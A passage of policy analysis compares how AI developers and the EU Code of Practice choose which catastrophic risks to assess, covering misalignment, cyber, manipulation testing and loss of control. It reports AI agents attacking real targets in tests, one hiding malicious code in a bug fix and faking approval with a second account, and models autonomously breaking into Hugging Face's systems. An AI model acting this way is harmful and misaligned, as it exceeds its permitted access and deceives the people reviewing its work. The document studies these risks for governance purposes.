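In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz raises a different worry, that a company that picks three threat models may attend to them "to the exclusion of other threat models". His best evidence is Anthropic's definition of "severe" misalignment. Misalignment is roughly a model acting in ways its developers would object to, and Anthropic calls it severe if it could contribute to one of the priority paths. Under that definition, misalignment that caused a disaster by some other route would not be severe.

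Anthropic argues that its list of eight paths to catastrophe through misalignment is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this unsatisfying and summarises the argument as saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of paths and found no better ones. Every list of risks ultimately depends on this kind of argument, but that dependence is a good reason to have some people keep looking for risks outside the list.

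### Why cyberattack is missing

OpenAI slowed and then paused work because of cyber risk. Anthropic's policy has no cyber category, although cyber incidents influenced its August report more than anything else did.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. It had removed the usual safeguards and allowed internet access. In ten runs, models acted on their own against real targets, taking 19 actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it.

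Anthropic responded by raising its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also attributes the change to recent cyber incidents. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". So Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about how models behave without supervision. None of the four priority threats directly covers the damage a criminal could do with the same cyber skills.

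Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but still finds it odd to exclude them. Anthropic treats them as a major danger in other documents. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate chapter on cyber, and its June 2026 proposal for a federal law lists offensive cyber operations as a priority.

Anthropic also held back Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and offered it only to invited partners until it had a more heavily filtered version for everyone else. A developer can evidently restrict a model because of a harm that its policy does not list. But Anthropic had not said in advance what level of hacking ability would lead it to restrict a model.

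### The plain meaning of "catastrophic"

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, so it covers the specific thresholds in statutes such as California's in separate compliance documents. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most and not expand it to cover "every obligation we face".

This has practical advantages. Legislatures define the term differently and may amend their definitions, and a company that rewrote its main safety policy each time could end up treating legal compliance as all that safety requires. The plain meaning can also include harms that a death count would miss. Anthropic lists automated research partly because it could upset the balance of power within and between nations, which might happen without anyone dying.

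The drawback is that nobody outside Anthropic can show that a harm qualifies. Critics can compare a harm with OpenAI's figures for deaths and dollars, but with Anthropic they can only argue that it would amount to a "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company decides what those words cover.

### Changes since February 2026

The latest edition of the policy appears to be the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. It still has the same four categories, but Anthropic has changed what several of them mean. The August Risk Report, which describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of 15 July, puts both weapons threats under one heading.

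The sabotage category is now called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". In February it included innocent mistakes by a model in particularly high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz reports that the August version excludes honest mistakes. He objects to this because much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental. The policy itself still covers sabotage that a model carries out "inadvertently".

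Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. The original threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, but a model must be able to replace the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others.

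The company has also redefined its threshold for automated research twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

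These revisions matter as much as changes to the list, because a company can keep a category and still move the point at which it must act. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust their thresholds whenever a model technically crosses one but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured the threshold anyway, because they committed to it in advance to avoid deciding under pressure.

### Who can question the choice

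Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The four listed threats are a minimum, so Anthropic could cover cyberattack in its next Risk Report without changing the policy.

Outside reviewers can examine whether a Risk Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic was right to redact parts of it. They can dispute any key claim and recommend ways to reduce the risks. In its policy, Anthropic does not specifically ask them whether it chose the right threats. A reviewer could still raise the question, because each report must include the selection criteria and reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential. Anthropic does not promise to change its list of threats in response.

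Reviewers have already used this freedom to disagree. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that threat. But METR was assessing a threat that Anthropic had already listed, and reviewers have much less to examine when a harm has no chapter in the report.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether the results were good. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one.

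## Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers: where company lists agree and differ

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own, although both companies had access to largely the same research.

Google sets the thresholds in its framework, called Critical Capability Levels, by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum ability a model would need to cause it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a new level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The change must happen through conversation with the model, so a model that only writes posts for a network of fake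 accounts would not obviously count. Flynn and colleagues said the addition built on the company's own research into how AI manipulates people, and they did not mention OpenAI.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, explains in one paragraph how the company identifies risks. Staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies, outside research and what they know about their models' abilities and tendencies. From "early research", they decided that significant or severe risks were most likely in four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment. Google says it keeps looking for others.

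From this, an outsider can learn what Google considered but not how it chose. Critics can argue that OpenAI misapplied its five tests, but Google publishes no such tests. A GovAI researcher who reviewed the new edition in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* thought that Google could justify its chosen levels better. The researcher also complained that the framework's governance section doesn't specify who makes which decisions or who can block a release.

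Google gives reasons for how much protection each harm needs. It thinks manipulation would do damage fairly slowly and society could defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. OpenAI's criteria make speed and the lack of a remedy conditions for listing a harm at all. Using these considerations to set the level of security, as Google does, seems better because a slow harm may need less security and still be worth measuring. But Google calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". In version 3.1, it also added lower thresholds meant to catch significant risks before they become severe, but set none for manipulation.

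### Can anyone measure manipulation?

Google has published a detailed account of how it tests for harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

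About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for their views again and gave them a chance to act, for instance by donating part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that, unknown to them, did not exist.

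The model was most effective on financial questions, where people who had chatted with it were more likely than those who had read the cards to change their minds about the funds and to stake a bonus on their choice. On public policy, it shifted beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate. It was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions did less than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

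In the conversations about policy, the researchers also found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the extra manipulation mostly did not change more minds. People tended to move less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to judge how dangerous a model is by how often it uses manipulative tactics.

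So testers can measure how much a conversation changes people's views and some of their real behaviour, compared with a control group, but this is still far from measuring severe harm. The stakes were a few dollars because no ethics board would approve an experiment that could ruin a participant. The main measure counts every change of mind, including those that followed a fair argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. They did not study groups of people or people using a model to produce propaganda, and they did not compare the model with a human canvasser. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

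The test results are further removed from real harm than those of biological testing, because we can infer little about an election from a change on a 100-point scale and Google gives no figure for how much change would be "substantial". That is a good reason to call the threshold exploratory, but not to leave out the category altogether, since Google has included it and produced a usable, if limited, test.

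Listing manipulation as a harm has led to more testing. The part on manipulation in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is about 15 pages long, roughly twice the length of the part on cyberattack, and includes independent outside testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse, however, has sections on cyberattack and CBRN weapons but none on manipulation.

There is also little sign that listing manipulation makes a model more reluctant to attempt it. The research group FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of extreme views. In August 2025, leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always tried when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Google's threshold concerns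 how well a model can manipulate, whereas FAR.AI measures how willing it is, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models improved, do not include persuasion in their main frameworks.

### Meta's four criteria

OpenAI took much of its method for choosing harms from Meta. Meta (2025) published its first framework in February, two months before OpenAI's second edition. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it set four criteria that a harm must meet.

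| Meta's criterion, February 2025 | What it requires | OpenAI's version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | Plausible, with a separate test for measurability |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Severe, with figures for deaths and economic damage |
| Net new | Existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in that actor's hands | Almost the same wording, with the tools of 2021 as an example |
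| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the impact at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | Almost the same wording |

OpenAI's main additions were numbers and a fixed date for comparison, which make its criteria easier to argue with than Meta's.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the four criteria and adds loss of control as a third category. The "net new" test now uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as its baseline, instead of a moving one, so a harm can no longer be removed from the list merely because existing chatbots make it possible.

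Meta also lowered its threshold for concern about a model. Its most serious level used to require that a model "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, but now a substantial contribution during development can be enough. However, Meta also changed the instruction for that level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations".

The new version includes an unusually frank admission from Meta that "some catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria", for example because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them. Meta calls these harms serious and assigns them to other safety processes. Its list of catastrophic risks therefore covers only those that it thinks need this particular kind of treatment, which a reader who sees only the title could easily miss.

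Meta had to adapt its method to cover loss of control. Normally it starts with a catastrophic outcome and works back to the model. For loss of control, it says that many of the possible disasters are not foreseeable, so it lists two failures that would come before them: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. It then assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This is a sensible way to handle a danger nobody can fully describe, but a company could treat manipulation the same way, by listing the loss of trustworthy elections and assuming that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

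Meta's list already covers some manipulation under cyber. One of its three cyber outcomes is mass fraud that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta's examples include "pig butchering", in which a swindler spends weeks building a relationship with the victim before taking their money. Anthropic leaves scams off its list, so two companies' "cyber" policies can cover quite different harms.

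A company may still test for harms that its framework does not list as catastrophic. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the new framework, covers the catastrophic categories and, separately, content safety and the model's general behaviour. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company also tested Muse Spark against its older policies on violence, child safety and crime before releasing it.

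### Twelve lists side by side

The table below updates the comparison of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* with newer documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The xAI entry lists the risks that the company assessed in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The table also includes Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

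| Company | Chemical or biological weapons | Nuclear or radiological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | |
| OpenAI | Yes | Research category | Yes | Yes | Only in its list for regulators | |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mass fraud, under cyberattack |
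| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Magic | Biological only | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| G42 | Biological only | No | Yes | No | No | |
| Naver | Yes, as an example of misuse | No | Not named | Yes | No | |
| Cohere | No | No | Malware | No | No | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

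Eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons in some form. They agree less on other harms, and nine list loss of control or automated research, five list nuclear weapons, and three list manipulation in their main frameworks.

Only NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, list discrimination. Cohere also lists child sexual exploitation, which no other company does. Both companies start from the setting in which someone will use a model. At NVIDIA, the risk categories that apply depend on a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. If a bank buys a model to screen loan applications, there is little risk that it will design a virus, and the most likely serious harm is that it will reject people of one race more often than others, which is illegal in many countries. A general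 chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no single setting, which partly explains why the largest developers start from the worst outcomes instead.

Cohere rejects some of the usual categories. Stelling and colleagues report that it excludes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google made almost the same observation about manipulation but listed it anyway, with a tentative threshold. Thin evidence therefore does not settle whether a harm belongs on a list. A company also has to decide who bears the risk of waiting for better evidence. Cohere's position on autonomy has become harder to defend, since models acted on their own against real targets during British government tests in July 2026.

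### How well companies explain their choices

Most companies give much less explanation than Cohere. Stelling and colleagues also graded how the twelve frameworks identify risks. One researcher scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the results. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI came first with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, Meta with 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI with 22% each. Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 7%. Most companies could improve a good deal by copying their rivals, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 47%.

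Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left a category out. Meta published criteria but did not say how the excluded harms failed them. No company scored above 10% for finding kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet. That criterion is mainly about open-ended testing of the models themselves, which may explain why Meta scored low even though its 2025 framework described workshops with outside experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes.

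SaferAI, which ran the study, graded what companies had written and could not see what they did in practice. It discloses that it also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The grades predate the latest frameworks from Anthropic and Meta.

Another problem is that SaferAI's scorecard, while encouraging companies to explain themselves, also encourages them to list the same harms. It marked companies partly on whether they covered four suggested areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind did well because it was the only company to cover all four. Cohere came last overall, for many reasons, but it got no obvious credit on this criterion for naming child sexual exploitation.

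### Agreement or imitation?

The Frontier Model Forum has done the most to turn separate lists into a common one. Its June 2025 taxonomy says that "consensus is emerging" around three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. Each of its members at the time covered at least two of them. Manipulation and discrimination were not among the three, and the Forum expects that other areas may join the consensus later. The Forum also lets members exchange information about threats.

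Agreement among companies would be a good reason to trust their answer if each had studied the evidence separately. This partly applies to biological weapons. OpenAI applies criteria to each harm, Anthropic ranks harms by expected damage and Meta works back from outcomes, yet all three include biological weapons, so that choice probably doesn't depend much on the method.

But the companies plainly read one another's work. OpenAI's criteria follow Meta's almost word for word in places. Google lists Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework, METR's collection of company policies and the Forum's technical reports among the sources that informed its framework. The Forum compiled its taxonomy by surveying its members, including Google. Part of what looks like outside confirmation is therefore the companies' own earlier opinion.

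Many of these companies also wrote their frameworks to keep a promise they made in Seoul in May 2024. It is sensible for a small firm with a deadline and no biologists to borrow from a larger one, and the public is probably safer for it. But when twelve companies have read the same three or four documents, their agreement does not amount to twelve independent judgments about which harms are catastrophic.

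The omissions test the two explanations better than the shared entries do. If ten companies had each considered discrimination and decided it did not belong, some should have been able to explain why. Judging by the scores for explaining exclusions, hardly any can, or they prefer not to. The companies' agreement on biological weapons seems to come mostly from their own assessments, but they seem to have adopted most of their shared omissions from earlier lists.

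Manipulation fits neither explanation very well. Google added it three months after the Forum published a consensus without it, so Google was not simply following its peers, and its best published evidence came after the change. But two months before the change, in July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice, which includes manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. Google did not give this as its reason. However, the review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not written a separate document for regulators. A harm that European law requires Google to consider therefore has to go on its main list.

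## The EU Code of Practice: the dispute over fundamental rights

Companies write their own definitions of catastrophic risk, but the EU's list starts from a definition in a statute. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model into the many products other firms build on it.

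The Act gives examples in its recitals, which explain the law and help courts interpret it but cannot override its articles. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, as well as threats to democratic processes, harm to privacy, and "harmful bias and discrimination". *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) says the legislators took this recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for AI developers. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

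The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the definition of those risks to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code. Following it does not conclusively prove that a provider has obeyed the law.

### From six risks to four

The experts listed six risks in their first draft, in November 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these were cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, reported that the draft included election interference and loss of trust in the media under manipulation. The experts mentioned privacy infringements and surveillance only as possible additions.

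A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, folded automated research into loss of control and kept the other five entries, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". That entry covered models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people or pass a bias on to many products at once, but it left out deliberate misuse. Signatories would have to treat all five risks as systemic. When looking for others, they would have to consider privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and large-scale harm to democratic processes.

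In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the experts moved discrimination from the main list to a group of risks described as "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes. They also rewrote the entry on manipulation and dropped its reference to elections.

The draft did not oblige providers to go through the new group and check for each risk, and critics called the group optional. That was slightly unfair, because providers still had to select any other risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

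The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), came out on 10 July 2025. It kept the four named risks from March and restored a reference to democratic processes in the entry on manipulation. The experts also added a duty to look for other risks.

| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
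|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Named risk | Named risk, if large-scale and illegal | For potential consideration | Providers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |
| Privacy | Possible addition | Providers must consider it | For potential consideration | Providers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not a named risk | Providers must consider it | For potential consideration | Providers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |
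| Threats to democracy | Part of manipulation | Part of manipulation, and providers must consider other threats | For potential consideration | Part of manipulation, and providers must consider other threats |

### What providers must do beyond the four

Suppose a company is about to release a model that employers will use to sort job applications. The final Code requires the company to assess the model for CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, regardless of its own view of those risks. For discrimination, the company has to work through three steps.

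The company first lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. The experts named five broad types to start from, including risks to fundamental rights. The company can't simply ignore discrimination, because signatories "will draw upon" examples the experts gave, which include non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material, public mental health and concentration of power.

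Next, the company analyses each risk on its list. The appendices to the *Safety & Security Chapter* set out three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the legal definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The case for calling a risk systemic is stronger if it materialises quickly, is irreversible, or grows as models become more capable or reach more people, but none of these characteristics is essential.

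Finally, the company decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk from this model. If so, the company must write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the risk, monitor it after release, and judge whether the risk is acceptable, as it must for cyberattack. If not, this chapter of the Code requires nothing more on discrimination.

Providers must therefore look for risks to fundamental rights, but they judge their own findings. Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the final version "tries to split the difference", which seems right. It improves on the March draft because a company must now reach a conclusion about discrimination that a regulator could ask it to defend. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can also influence which risks providers consider. Providers must take account of relevant information from the Office and its scientific panel when they compile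 their lists of risks, so the Office could draw attention to a neglected risk without rewriting the Code.

### The drafters' case

The experts gave two main reasons for shortening the list. First, they wrote in the third draft that they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Second, they considered the removed risks serious but "better addressed" by other laws or by the AI Act's rules for AI systems, meaning the finished products that firms build from models.

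The second reason makes sense for many kinds of discrimination. Whether a hiring tool is unfair depends on the job, the employer's instructions and who applies. The employer or the firm that built the tool can check the tool's decisions against real applications, while the model's developer may never see one. By contrast, a developer can test whether a model explains how to culture a virus without knowing anything about its customers.

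A short list was also more practical, because each systemic risk creates a lot of work for companies. The experts considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and normally required outside evaluators as well as the company's own. A longer list might have made the Code hard to comply with or discouraged companies from signing it. In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs said they had written it for only about five to fifteen providers. They also urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

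The drafters also took existing company practice into account. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a 2025 letter to the Commission from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and others, quotes the chairs as explaining that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a framework like those "many companies are already using". The groups replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse.

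This is a good objection. A company may reasonably leave discrimination out of a voluntary policy about extreme events, but that omission is weak evidence of what a statute covers, particularly one that names fundamental rights. Building on existing practice makes much more sense for deciding how a company should test for a risk than for deciding which risks the public cares about.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) made a similar complaint about the first draft, when discrimination was still on the list. The company argued that the six categories followed the priorities of a few large developers. It wanted more attention to accidental harms from the widespread use of immature AI, such as a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, or people losing access to benefits because a model misread their files.

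Hugging Face also dismissed CBRN weapons as a remote concern and loss of control as speculative. Its view of loss of control is harder to defend since OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face's systems. Its point about accidents has held up better. An outage of that kind could be sudden, huge and the result of relying on advanced models, so it might well count as systemic under the final Code, but a provider would have to identify the risk itself because the Code has no named category for it.

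### What the legal definition supports

The definition in Article 3(65) supports the drafters on one important point. Harm to fundamental rights is one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate without being a frontier model. Recital 111 also supports the drafters, because it starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

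On 25 March 2025, the politicians who had led the negotiations on the Act rejected this reading in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They came from several parties in the European Parliament and from Spain's presidency of the Council, which represents the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the question of which risks a provider must assess. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators thought a systemic risk could also come simply from many people adopting a model.

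Article 51 gives this argument some support, because it allows the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues use the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that did not appear to use enough computing power to qualify automatically. The Commission could still classify it on other grounds, such as its number of users. It would be odd to bring a model under the rules because it has so many users and then disregard every risk that comes from having so many.

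But Article 51 classifies models, and Article 3(65) still defines systemic risk. The negotiators' letter is useful evidence of what they intended, but courts interpret the text the legislators adopted, and a letter written afterwards cannot remove a condition from it. The drafters were probably right to apply the capability requirement, and the critics were wrong to treat every large-scale threat to fundamental rights as systemic.

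It doesn't follow that discrimination fails the requirement. The second draft included specificity to high-impact capabilities among the considerations the experts had used to choose their five risks, and discrimination was one of those risks. The law did not change between December and March. The experts were entitled to change their minds between drafts, but they explained the new result in a few sentences and did not say why their earlier assessment had been mistaken.

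If "specific to" means that a risk must be impossible without a frontier model, then much manipulation fails the test too, since election interference is much older than such models. The drafters dealt with this by defining manipulation narrowly, in terms of models that significantly enhance the ability to persuade, deceive or target people. They could have written a similar entry for discrimination, covering, for example, bias in capable models that make complicated decisions about people with little human review, and the December entry was already close to that.

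Discrimination has a stronger case for being counted as a systemic risk if a risk only has to grow with capability. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites research showing that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. However, the final Code treats growth with capability as only a contributing characteristic, so this evidence would help to show that the risk is systemic but would not be enough on its own.

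Child sexual abuse material is harder for the critics to fit into Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk, however terrible the harm. People can make such images with fairly modest models, so the risk is not obviously specific to the most advanced ones. This difficulty is strange in a law meant to protect people from the worst effects of AI, but it comes largely from the article's wording rather than from the experts who applied it.

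### Do other laws fill the gap?

The drafters' argument that other rules deal better with these risks holds only if those rules apply. CDT examined the rules individually and found gaps in each.

The AI Act's rules for AI systems cover only certain uses, so a firm can build a product on a powerful model without triggering most of them. Even when the rules apply, the firm has to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. If bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it. The firm may also know little about how the model was trained, because the draft Code did not require the developer to tell it much about the training.

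The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few dominant companies and requires no such assessment. EU data protection law is more relevant to privacy, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model.

These gaps weaken the drafters' case most where only the developer can act. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a public collection of images for training AI. Outside researchers were able to find child sexual abuse material in it because the data was open. Most developers keep their training data closed, so nobody downstream can search it or remove images from it. Firms that buy access to a model can only block some of the bad outputs.

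The EU has since postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Some of the protection that the drafters relied on in 2025 is therefore still not in force. The same package of amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For that harm, a direct ban is probably better than asking a few large developers to assess the risk. But the ban did not exist when the drafters took the harm off the compulsory list, and legislators presumably passed it because they thought existing law was not enough.

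### Who had a voice in the drafting

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, far more than any company has publicly consulted about its own list. The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 responses and the second 336. The chairs also met member states and members of the European Parliament. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), welcomed the openness of the process.

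The drafters explained their changes in notes attached to the third draft, so outsiders can argue about them in detail. OpenAI explained its decision to drop persuasion in a single paragraph of its framework.

But the developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which most participants did not. The drafters disclosed these meetings and had an obvious reason to hold them, because only the developers know how they test their models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the arrangement gave technology companies "structural advantages" and helped them weaken the rules. Euronews (2025) reported that the groups based this on interviews and lobbying papers. In one confidential paper, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

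In June the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They said the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). Later that month, as the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*).

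This is decent evidence that the largest developers had better access than anyone else, but much weaker evidence that they removed discrimination from the list. The timing fits, since Meta attacked the second draft and the third was narrower. But Meta was complaining about the draft as a whole, and the drafters had a respectable legal reason for the change. The business-minded appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, also criticised the third draft, calling its treatment of fundamental rights an "unacceptable deviation" from what lawmakers expected. Firms that build products on other companies' models have their own reasons to want the developers to do more of the work.

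The critics had some influence too. They did not get discrimination back onto the main list, but after their protests the experts replaced "potential consideration" with a duty to compile and analyse a wider set of risks. The civil-society letter suggested that the drafters were cautious because the chairs were under "huge pressure" to produce a Code that as many companies as possible would sign.

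### Signatures and enforcement

The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the Code in August 2025. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

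A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Meta has to assess systemic risks under Article 3(65), but it must find its own way to show that it has done so. In a note in the second draft of December 2024, the AI Office observed that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign, and suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines. That would have made the Office openly responsible for the choice of harms. Instead, the experts chose them and the Commission approved their choice as part of a voluntary code.

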